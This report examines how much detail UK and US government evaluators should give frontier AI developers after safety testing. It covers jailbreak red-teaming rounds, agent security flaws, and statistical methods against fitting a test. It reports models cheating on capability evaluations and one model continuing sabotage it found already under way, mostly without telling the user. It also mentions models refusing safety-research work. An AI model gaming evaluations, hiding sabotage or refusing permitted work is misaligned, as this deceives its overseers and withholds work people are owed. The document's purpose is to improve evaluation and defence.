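# What detail government evaluators should give developers after testing a frontier model

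## What an evaluator knows after a test, and what it could report

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or surpasses the most capable existing models. Several governments now test such models for dangerous abilities, often before release. After each test, the government body that ran it (the evaluator) must decide how much of what it learned to share with the company that built the model and can change it (the developer).

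The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US centre became CAISSI in 2026, but most of its published work still carries the older name. NIST describes its remit in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests that concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in 10 other countries, including France and Japan.

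These evaluators mostly test by invitation. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked US companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. CAISI also relies on agreements. When it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models the public has never used. Because access is voluntary, a developer that learns nothing from one test has less reason to offer its next model for another.

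### How a test runs

According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, much of the work comes before the model arrives. Staff design the tests, write down how they will score them, and draft the report of results, including the headline statements they expect to make. AISI compares this to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a method before they see any data. Preparing early also saves time, which matters because the developer may be close to releasing the model.

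The developer then gives the evaluator access, ideally to more than customers will get. AISI asks for both the version meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to give the model extra training on particular tasks. Practice is similar in the United States, where developers frequently supply CAISI with models that have safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST.

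AISI planned its testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two devising new attacks by hand and closely reading individual successes and failures. The deepest tier takes several weeks. Specialists probe the model, and AISI may also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI called the tiers a work in progress and left open how far a less intensive test can replace a more intensive one.

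Each test consists of test items, which are single questions, tasks or attacks. Some are easy to score, such as a common kind of hacking task in which the model either finds a "flag" hidden in a computer system or does not. Open-ended questions need a grading rubric, in which domain experts list what a full or partial answer contains. A second language model applies the rubric, and AISI checks its marks against those of human experts.

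After a test, the evaluator has the score, the model's replies, the prompts and tools that worked, and often a good idea of why they worked. It also knows its test's weak points, such as how little time staff had or which kinds of attack they never tried. A finding is one weakness or dangerous ability that the evaluator has observed and can describe, so a test that produces dozens of bad replies may yield only two or three findings.

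### Capability, safeguard and alignment tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, regardless of its safeguards. A high score is the bad result, and a developer can rarely fix it as it would a software bug, because the chemistry a student needs to learn can also help someone make poison. The developer can instead delay the release, restrict the model to customers it has vetted, or add stronger safeguards before releasing it.

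A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections, such as refusal training and filters that scan requests and replies, stop harmful use. The most serious finding is usually a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a field. The developer can respond to a bad result with more refusal training or a better filter, and details of particular attacks help most directly with these fixes.

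Evaluators run alignment tests to find out whether a model behaves as intended when it could do otherwise, for example by deceiving its users. AISI has tested four models for signs that they would sabotage AI safety research. According to a summary on the website Nexairi Mentis, AISI confirmed no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do the work. If the models had sabotaged the research, filtering users' requests would have helped little, because no user had asked for anything harmful. The developer would have had to retrain the models or restrict what they could do without supervision.

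One test item can yield more than one kind of finding. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISI, measures both how much a model could help a novice and where its safeguards fall short. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports a capability result, that the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and a safeguard result, that models mostly went on to answer even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

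Capability tests also reveal alignment findings. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In these cases, a model appears to complete a hard task but has exploited a flaw in the task or its surroundings. A developer that saw only the score would credit the model with an ability it may lack and would not know that it had cheated. So even a short report needs to state which kind of result it contains.

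### An invented test with 500 harmful requests

In this invented example, an evaluator runs a safeguard test with 500 harmful requests: 200 about hacking, 150 about biology and 150 about chemistry. Staff present each request in one of several disguises. The limit is 5%, so the model may answer at most 25. It answers 40, or 8%. Staff read the 40 replies and trace them to three weaknesses, one of which is a universal jailbreak in biology.

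The evaluator could report this at six levels of detail, from the bare result to everything it has. Each level includes the ones before it.

| Level of detail | What the developer reads |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Verdict | Fail. The model exceeded the 5% limit. |
| 2. Scores by risk area | The model answered 40 of 500 requests (8%): biology 27 of 150 (18%), hacking 8 of 200 (4%), chemistry 5 of 150 (3.3%). |
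| 3. A description of each weakness | A fixed passage of text, pasted in front of a request, works on most biology requests (24 answers in 30 attempts). The filter misses requests in one less common language (10 answers). The filter also reads each message on its own, so a harmful task split over several messages gets through (6 answers). |
| 4. Examples the developer can reproduce | For each weakness, two or three complete conversations, with the exact wording, the model version and the settings. |
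| 5. Test items and grading rules | All 500 requests in their disguises, and the rules by which graders decided whether a vague or partial reply counted as an answer. |
| 6. The evaluator's tools and methods | The software that sends and varies the attacks, and the procedure by which staff found the jailbreak. |

A verdict is a result with only a few possible values, such as pass or fail. Here the developer learns that it has a problem, and the evaluator discloses almost nothing else. But the developer has to guess what to fix, and a lucky guess can mislead both sides. Suppose its engineers happen to fix the language gap and the split messages but never discover the jailbreak. The model now answers 24 requests, or 4.8%, and passes, even though anyone who knows the jailbreak can still get answers to about four in five biology requests.

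Scores by risk area would at least direct the engineers to biology, the only field with a failure rate above 5%. They would also reveal which fields the evaluator tests and how heavily it weights each, which would slightly help a developer that wants to prepare for the test. But the scores don't show whether biology's 18% failure rate comes from one large weakness or 27 small ones, which would need different repairs.

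The third level lets the developer look for the root cause, the underlying fault that produces a whole class of failures. "The filter reads each message on its own" is close to a root cause. An engineer who knows it can write new examples without seeing the evaluator's, and can change how the filter works instead of blocking particular phrases. But the evaluator can no longer surprise the developer with this weakness. If the next test uses the same less common language, a good result will show that the developer closed that gap, but will show little about how the model handles gaps nobody has described.

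With reproducible examples, the developer can replay a conversation, confirm that the reply was harmful, and replay it again after the repair. Those conversations then lose their value as evidence, because the developer can train the model to refuse those exact words. Such training would be fitting the test, which means raising the test result without an equal improvement in what the test is meant to measure. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping held-out items, which the developer never sees, to check whether an improvement is real. AISI applies a similar rule to its own staff, who adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. AISI warns that using the same tasks for both can make a model look more capable than it is.

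At level 5 the developer can run the whole test itself, as often as it likes, and can challenge the marking where a grader has treated a harmless reply as an answer. The serious drawback for the evaluator is that the developer could block the wording of just 15 of the 40 requests that got through, reach the limit of 25, and leave all three weaknesses open. Scale held back the DualChem questions for this reason. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on those items and less well on new ones.

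If the evaluator shared its tools and methods, the developer could look for weaknesses that the evaluator has not found yet, which may be more useful than any list of known ones. But the evaluator would lose much of its independence, because a developer that had already run the evaluator's search would have dealt with whatever that search can find. Some of this material is also too sensitive to share, because AISI's work on how an attacker might proceed often draws on secret information about particular threats. Other parts are already public. AISI publishes Inspect, the software framework in which it writes its tests, and this does not reveal the attacks. Several other national institutes also use Inspect.

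The right amount of detail also depends on the kind of test. After a capability test, a developer deciding whether to delay a release may need little more than scores and an account of how close the model came to a dangerous threshold. The same kind of report on a safeguard test would not show the developer's engineers what to fix.

### Telling the developer and telling the public

What the evaluator tells the developer and what it publishes are separate decisions. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts among those who receive AISI's findings, in addition to what it publishes. The developer can use a working jailbreak to fix the vulnerability, but almost no one else can, and publishing it would make it available to attackers.

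Published results therefore tend to be broad. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of testing. AISI also published a finding that two leading open models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That finding is useful to a minister or a bank and reveals no test items. Governments sometimes publish less. The White House settled a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

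An evaluator can share some facts about a test with either audience at little risk. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a result is hard to interpret without context such as who ran the test, what access and time they had, and who paid them. The paper scored 20 evaluation reports, published by developers and outside testers from 2023 to 2025, on how fully they gave this kind of information. The average was 0.86 out of 2, with 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. An evaluator could state, for example, that it had five days and no version of the model without safeguards. This would help readers judge how much confidence to place in a pass, and no developer could use it to fit a model to the test.

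The harder choice is how much of the findings to share. AISI wrote that it still had to work this out with companies, so that they could trust its results and make effective repairs "without revealing our full testing methodology". In the invented case, the developer will say in a few weeks that it has fixed the model and ask for a retest. Before then, the evaluator must decide how far down the table to go so that the developer can find the jailbreak and the retest is still informative.

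## How detailed findings lead to fixes

After reading a finding, the developer has to reproduce the failure, identify its root cause, change the model or its safeguards, and show in a retest that the change worked. The evaluator can help with each step without sharing everything it knows.

### From report to repair

Reproducing a failure requires the most exact information. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so an engineer who tries an attack once and gets a refusal has learned little. If the attack works half the time, one attempt has a 50% chance of failing, but five attempts have only about a 3% chance of all failing. The engineer therefore needs the success rate along with the reproducible examples of level 4 in the invented test. The settings in those examples matter because evaluators often work with some protections switched off. A failure that appears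 only with a filter off may never occur in the product, and an engineer who doesn't know the filter was off may dismiss the finding as a mistake.

The developer does most of the root-cause analysis because it has the code and the training data. A description of the weakness (level 3) shows the developer's engineers where to look, but the evaluator can only describe what it could observe. In the invented test, the evaluator's staff could tell from outside that tasks split over several messages got past the filter. If the developer had also shown them the filter's score for each message, they could have confirmed that the filter checks each message separately.

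The fix depends on the cause. The developer might add refusal training, improve a filter, or correct an ordinary programming error in the product. Engineers also have to check how the fix affects harmless requests, because a filter that blocked every chemistry question would remove the vulnerability but make the product useless to chemists.

The 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's published description of the model's safety testing, shows how these two aims can conflict. OpenAI measured how the model handles biology requests without help from its filters. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But it gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the most severe requests, up from 4.2%. A retest that covered only harmful requests would miss the drop in wrong refusals.

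The developer can begin the retest by replaying the evaluator's examples itself. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI keeps jailbreaks from earlier testing and checks that each new model still resists them. Such checks show only that known attacks remain blocked, so the evaluator still needs held-out test items.

In the invented test, all 24 conversations in which the biology jailbreak worked contain the same fixed passage of text. A filter that recognised only that passage would block all of them, so the evaluator could not check a fix properly by giving the developer three and retesting with the other 21. It would need to retest with reworded versions of the passage that the developer had not seen. So the developer can do its part of the work with levels 3 and 4, and does not need the full set of test items or the evaluator's tools at any step.

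### What AISI and CAISI have said about feedback

Neither institute has published a rule on how much detail it gives. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set out its first position in February 2024 in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Under that approach, it keeps its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It doesn't aim to designate any system as safe, gives no warranty that its feedback is accurate, and leaves release decisions to the developer. The feedback is therefore advice that a developer may ignore, and following it doesn't earn government approval.

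Eight months later, in its early lessons, AISI said the science was not mature enough for an evaluation to serve as a certification. But it said developers could strengthen their safeguards after hearing about particular attacks, or about areas where the model answers openly harmful requests. AISI also asked for regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during testing, which would let both sides clear up findings that a written report left vague.

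The same post mentions guarantees that the company will not log the tests. These matter a great deal in deciding how much detail to share, because an evaluator usually sends its requests to a model running on the developer's computers. A developer that logged those requests could read the test items and attacks even if the official report left them out. AISI was still working out how much to share in general and how to disclose findings that bear on national security, where classification may limit what it can share.

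The US agreements of May 2026 are no more precise, at least in public. NIST said they support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The announcement sets no minimum or maximum level of detail for feedback, and because improvements are voluntary, the agreements leave repairs to the developer. On the same day, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering high-risk capabilities and the testing of safeguards.

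System cards give a better idea of what evaluators pass on in practice, although a developer may receive more than it publishes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports AISI's capability results as scores and a judgement. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside them, but cautioned that its test networks were simpler than real ones. OpenAI could use these results to decide who should have access to the model without knowing what the 32 steps were.

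In its alignment tests, AISI found no confirmed sabotage when the model worked on safety research without prompting. When AISI placed the model in the middle of sabotage that had already begun, the model continued it in about 1% of cases, and in most of those cases it didn't tell the user. AISI also found that monitoring systems with access to the model's written reasoning caught unwanted behaviour much more reliably than those with access only to its actions. A developer can use that finding to design its monitoring around the reasoning, without seeing any test items.

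For the safeguard test, AISI reported actual jailbreaks to OpenAI, and the system card leaves out how they worked.

### The cases that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of working with both institutes. These accounts are still the fullest public descriptions of how government evaluators' findings led to fixes.

One case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and browses the web on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system was built, then tested the released version in July and found two security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had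 logged in.

At first, CAISI believed that other protections would stop anyone from exploiting the flaws. After more analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time. It reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The working attack probably made a large difference to how OpenAI responded, because it succeeded half the time and was hard to dismiss. A report of two flaws that seemed harmless would have given the company little reason to hurry. Part of the problem was also in conventional software, which probably helped because engineers can fix software much faster than they can retrain a model. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI, so the evidence that the fix was complete is the company's own statement.

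AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was slower and went through many rounds. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and AISI tested again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

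Some of those reports led to changes in the product's engineering, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to more training of the classifiers, the smaller models that flag harmful content. OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and measure the improvement. AISI tested the whole product as well as the model, and so found configuration errors that let harmful material through unchecked. If AISI had given only a verdict after each round, OpenAI might have spent weeks retraining a classifier that never received the harmful material.

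According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of automatic warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's testers, but an ordinary attacker who triggered that many warnings would probably have been banned before finishing.

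Anthropic made a larger repair to its safeguards, which rely mainly on filters called Constitutional Classifiers to prevent jailbreaks. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of these filters, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company patched some of these weaknesses individually. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, not just the reported attack.

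A redesign of that kind takes far more work than a patch, and a company needs to understand why an attack worked before it can see that a patch won't be enough. So the report has to explain the attack as well as give an example of it. With only the example, Anthropic's engineers could have blocked the attack and reasonably believed they had finished.

In all of this work, the developers also gave the evaluators a great deal of information. Anthropic gave the government testers versions of its models with different amounts of protection, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores as the tests ran. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. This access made the reports more useful because the testers could see which layer of protection had failed. It also made some attacks easier to find, and OpenAI points out that people without such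 access would have found them much harder to discover. A report that doesn't describe the testers' access may therefore make a weakness look more urgent than it is.

The developer sometimes supplies the harmful requests too. Anthropic shared specific prohibited requests and its criteria for judging replies. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, it used harmful hacking requests that OpenAI provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In such a test, the developer already has much of level 5, and the evaluator can withhold only its attacks and methods.

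### How far a repair reaches

Developers can block the attack described in a report more easily than they can block similar attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Rapid Response*. They gave a defence a few successful jailbreaks to learn from, along with many similar ones generated by a language model. Of the five methods they compared, training a filter to check incoming requests worked best.

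Given only one example of each jailbreak strategy, that filter reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For variants it had not been adapted to, the factor was more than 15. If an attack had originally worked 60% of the time, its success rate would fall to about 0.25% in the first case and 4% in the second. So a developer may need very few examples from an evaluator, provided they cover each separate weakness. The researchers could tell that the filter was much weaker against unfamiliar variants only because they had kept some variants out of its training.

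The experiment is two years old, and it used known types of attack. In real testing, the evaluator can invent a new attack after each fix. AISI did this repeatedly in 2026, and the results were less encouraging.

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April 2026. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model. The jailbreak worked on all the harmful hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version held up.

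AISI did retest GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports several rounds in which AISI submitted jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Before release, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

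This is the best public evidence on whether such repairs fix more than the reported attacks, and it suggests that these fixed little more. AISI had advantages that an outsider lacks, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live information on what the classifiers had flagged. Even so, if the repairs had removed the root causes, each round should have taken AISI longer than the last. The system card doesn't give times for the separate rounds, so "within hours" could hide such an increase.

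OpenAI's own figures have a similar limit. The company ran a very large automated search for jailbreaks and used the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards working, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. The final result covers only that attack, and OpenAI's engineers knew exactly what it was. CybersecAsia reports a comparable figure from Anthropic. After Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic updated a classifier and said it now blocked that specific exploit in more than 99% of cases.

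In ordinary software, too, a patch can stop a reported attack but miss its root cause. The problem is worse with language models because people can phrase a request in so many ways. OpenAI has since put more effort into the model itself. Its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques. It doesn't say how many of those jailbreaks its engineers had already seen, so it's unclear how much of the gain extends to new attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes new rounds of automated attacks that would be more informative on this point, but it doesn't report their results.

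### Whether feedback has made safeguards stronger

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The attacks worked almost equally well, with success rates of 98% and 89%. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the improvement is in how much time and skill an attacker needs.

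The figures don't show whether the testing and feedback done in the same period caused the 40-fold gap. AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that the same company made them, so some of the gap may reflect which developers AISI happened to compare. In a separate comparison of two recent models from different developers, the same kind of jailbreak took 30 minutes for one model and five hours for the other.

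Companies were also adding new protections at the time, such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's training of models to reason about safety rules. They might well have done so without any government report. AISI attributes the strength of a company's safeguards mostly to the effort and resources the company puts into them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI researcher Xander Davies also attributed it to engineering investment rather than to more intelligent models. Feedback could have made that investment more effective by directing it at the right weaknesses, but neither source measures this.

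The 10 minutes the expert took to break the first system is a slightly misleading measure of its security, because the expert used a weakness that was already public, while the second system required a new attack. If the developer blocked that one well-known method, the next attempt might take far longer even though little else had changed.

To isolate the effect of feedback, an evaluator would have to give some developers only a verdict and others detailed findings about similar safeguards, then attack all the safeguards with new material. The closest comparison in AISI's data is within a single model, where a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours and one for another kind of harmful request took 10 minutes. Developers have concentrated on biology, so focused work does seem to make safeguards harder to break. But the same model remained easy to break elsewhere, which is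 a reason for evaluators to report weaknesses in each risk area separately.

### The companies as witnesses

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the 2025 accounts themselves and chose which cases to describe. Both benefit if customers and governments believe their safeguards are improving. AISI welcomed the two accounts on the same day, in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, but the post contains no findings of its own. AISI needs these companies to keep giving it access, so its praise is weaker evidence than a retest result would be.

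The accounts also leave out figures that would help a sceptical reader. OpenAI says that it "triaged" (sorted by urgency) more than a dozen reports and that some led to fixes, but it doesn't say how many remained open. Anthropic gives no total. It reports that it patched certain weaknesses and is using a more recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards, but it doesn't say that it has fixed that jailbreak.

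The objection is weaker for the later system card. A company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would be unlikely to disclose that a government team broke them in every round and expected to do so again. AISI could also contradict a false account of its own work, at least in general terms. It is therefore likely that the specific events happened as described, for example that CAISI reported a working attack and OpenAI fixed it quickly.

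Some evidence comes from outside the companies and governments. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

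The two stronger models come from the two companies that described their work with government testers in 2025. Detailed feedback may have helped, or those companies may simply spend more on safeguards. GPT-5.6 held up better here than against AISI, which succeeded within hours, probably because AISI could see inside the safeguards and began before OpenAI had finished its repairs. The two results suggest that the released model resists outsiders fairly well but would still fail against a skilled attacker with inside information.

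There is good evidence that a developer can use a detailed report to block the attack it describes, sometimes within a day. The broader claim that such reports made the safeguards substantially stronger overall depends mainly on AISI's opinion, as OpenAI relayed it. AISI could support that claim better, while revealing very little to attackers, by publishing for each finding the date it told the developer, the date the developer reported a fix, and the result of the retest.

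## How feedback lets a developer fit the test

The retest in the invented example is useful only if it shows how the repaired model handles harmful requests in general. If the evaluator reuses the same 500 requests, the feedback it already gave the developer makes the result less reliable. This can happen even when nobody at the company wants to game the test.

### How a score gives away something about the items

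The 500 requests are a sample of all the harmful requests people might make. The true rate is the share of all such requests the model would answer, and the measured rate is the share of the 500 it did answer. The two rates can differ by chance. A model with a true rate of 8% will answer 40 of the 500 on average, but it could easily answer 34 or 46.

Suppose the developer builds ten versions of its filter, all with a true rate of 8%, and the evaluator reports only the total for each. If chance affects each version's result independently, the best version will answer about 31 of the 500 requests, because it happens to suit that particular set. The developer has good reason to keep that version and build on it. The measured rate has then fallen to about 6% while the true rate is still 8%, even though the developer has done nothing wrong and the evaluator has shown it none of the requests. The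 effect would be smaller in practice, because real versions of one filter would fail on many of the same requests.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this problem adaptive overfitting. It is adaptive because the developer uses feedback on earlier versions to choose each new one.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone could deliberately exploit feedback in a machine learning competition, where the organiser scores each entry against hidden answers. The attacker submits lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then takes the majority answer for each item. On average, the kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

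In the simulation, the organiser computed scores from 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden answers. The attacker's final list did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. The attacker had learned nothing about the subject. It had improved its list using only the scores, without any item-by-item marks.

### How far the measured rate can drift

This effect has a limit, which depends on how many different replies the developer could have received. The derivation has three steps.

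Suppose the developer finishes its model before it learns anything about the test, and the evaluator draws n items at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than e is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). This bound shrinks quickly as n grows.

Second, suppose the evaluator has already given r replies, each with m possible values. The developer's next version depends on which of the mʳ possible sequences of replies it received, so at most mʳ different versions could come up for this test. The measured rate can mislead the evaluator only if it is misleading for at least one of those versions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used this counting argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* to show that feedback multiplies the chance of a misleading result by at most mʳ.

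Third, set that chance equal to a small number d and solve for the gap:

gap = √( (r ln m + ln(2/d)) / (2n) )

The measured rate will be within this distance of the true rate, except with probability d. For the invented test, where n = 500, setting d = 0.05 gives the following results.

| What the developer has already received | Possible histories | Largest gap | True rate that a measured 5% could hide |
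| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 6 points | 11% |
| Ten pass/fail replies | 1,024 | 10 points | 15% |
| Ten total scores (0 to 500) | about 10²⁷ | 26 points | 31% |
| One item-by-item report | about 10¹⁵⁰ | 59 points | 64% |

Ten rounds of scores by risk area (level 2 of the earlier table) would allow a gap of 40 points. A single report that marks each item right or wrong is worse than ten rounds of totals of any kind, because the developer learns exactly which requests got through.

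These figures describe the worst case. To reach them, a developer would have to exploit the replies about as aggressively as Blum and Hardt's attacker, whereas most engineers respond to a bad score by looking for a fault. Even the 6 points in the first row are conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true rate, and measured rates vary less when the true rate is low than when it is near 50%. For a model with a true rate of 8%, the ordinary margin of error on 500 items is about 2.4 points.

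The formula also isn't useful for written findings. A paragraph has so many possible wordings that the calculated bound on the gap between the measured and true rates exceeds 100 points. Yet a developer that reads "the filter checks each message separately" will probably make a repair that lowers both rates. With a bound this wide, the old items can no longer guarantee much about the model, but the developer hasn't necessarily fitted the test.

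An evaluator can restore the guarantee by drawing 500 new requests for the retest, which brings the gap back to 6 points regardless of what it has disclosed about the old ones. An evaluator that reuses the old requests would need a test of about 1,440 requests to stay within 6 points after ten pass/fail replies, and about 13,400 after ten total scores.

### Two algorithms that reveal less

Computer scientists have also looked for ways to keep answering questions about one hidden set of items. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, which they call Thresholdout, lets the developer work freely on practice items and controls what it learns about the hidden ones. Applied to the invented test, it would run like this:

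1. The developer measures a new version on the practice items and reports the rate.
2. The evaluator measures the same version on the hidden items and compares the two rates.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, the evaluator sends back the developer's own figure. The developer learns only that its figure is about right.
4. If they differ by more, the evaluator sends the rate on the hidden items with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
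5. When the budget reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering.

The evaluator also adds a random error to the threshold, so the developer can't find out exactly where it is. These errors keep the developer from detecting, and so from fitting, the contribution of any single item. A developer that keeps improving on the practice items without fitting them receives almost no new information, so the evaluator can answer a very large number of its questions.

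With the settings that Dwork and colleagues use in their main theorem, however, the formal guarantee would require more than 100,000 hidden items to keep ten replies within ten points, even if only one reply used up any budget. They chose simple constants over tight ones, so a practical version might need fewer. But the counting argument gives the same ten-point guarantee with 500 items if the evaluator sends ten plain verdicts. The reusable holdout is better suited to a company that checks thousands of versions against a huge data set.

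Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, and it reveals little about the test if nearly all the answers are the same. An evaluator can use that idea without new software by ending the process as soon as a version passes. The developer then reaches the last round only if all ten earlier replies were fails. Only 11 versions could ever reach the test, instead of 1,024 at the last round alone, and the largest gap falls from 10 points to 8.

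In Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organiser chooses a margin, for example 2 points. If a new entry beats the best published score by more than the margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest 2 points. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the best published score.

Suppose a developer's first version answers 8% of the requests, and the evaluator reports "8%". The second version answers 7.2%, and the evaluator again reports "8%". The third answers 5.4%, which is more than 2 points better, so the evaluator reports "6%". The fourth answers 4.6%, and the evaluator still reports "6%". The developer never learns about the small ups and downs that the attack depends on. Because the published score can improve only a limited number of times, there are also far fewer possible sequences of reported scores.

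With ordinary scores, an attacker can make the error grow with the square root of the number of entries. With the Ladder, the error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so a thousand entries cause little more error than a hundred. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real entries from a competition to predict the quality of photographs, using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. The rankings hardly changed, so the organiser would have lost little by hiding small improvements.

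The Ladder reports the score of the best version so far, which suits a competition, but a government needs to know about the version that the company will release. If the developer's fifth version answered 12% of the requests, the Ladder would still report the earlier 6%. A safety evaluator using the Ladder would need to add a rule that the company may release only the version that earned the published score.

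One company could also collect replies through several teams or models. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses competitors with more than one account and finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. So an evaluator that tests three of a company's models on the same items should count all the replies together.

Neither algorithm helps engineers find a fault. Both protect a test that returns scores, but neither would protect it if evaluators also gave developers the descriptions and examples that lead to repairs.

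### How much fitting happens in practice

The best evidence on reused tests that return only scores comes from Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions. Entrants see their scores on one part of the hidden data throughout the competition, and Kaggle decides the final ranking on another part that nobody has used. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) cites these competitions as clear evidence of the problem, reporting that comparing the two scores frequently revealed significant overfitting.

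But a larger study by Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined about a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial fitting, according to the summary in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the result more narrowly, as no significant fitting in classification competitions.

Image recognition gives a similar result. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection. When another group built new test sets by the original procedure, accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet and by 3 to 15% on a smaller collection, CIFAR-10. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. A government evaluator could misread a retest in the same way, because the new requests may be harder than the old ones. It can check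 by running a model that predates the feedback on both sets of requests.

Blum and Hardt suggest that fitting is often small partly because a competitor who uses the score only to check whether a new entry clearly beats the last one is, in effect, following the Ladder voluntarily. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that fitting is harder when each item has many possible answers, as in ImageNet. Safeguard tests are easier to fit because the model either answers a request or doesn't, and because they often have hundreds of items instead of tens of thousands. But a government evaluator might reply only ten times, while a popular competition returns thousands of scores.

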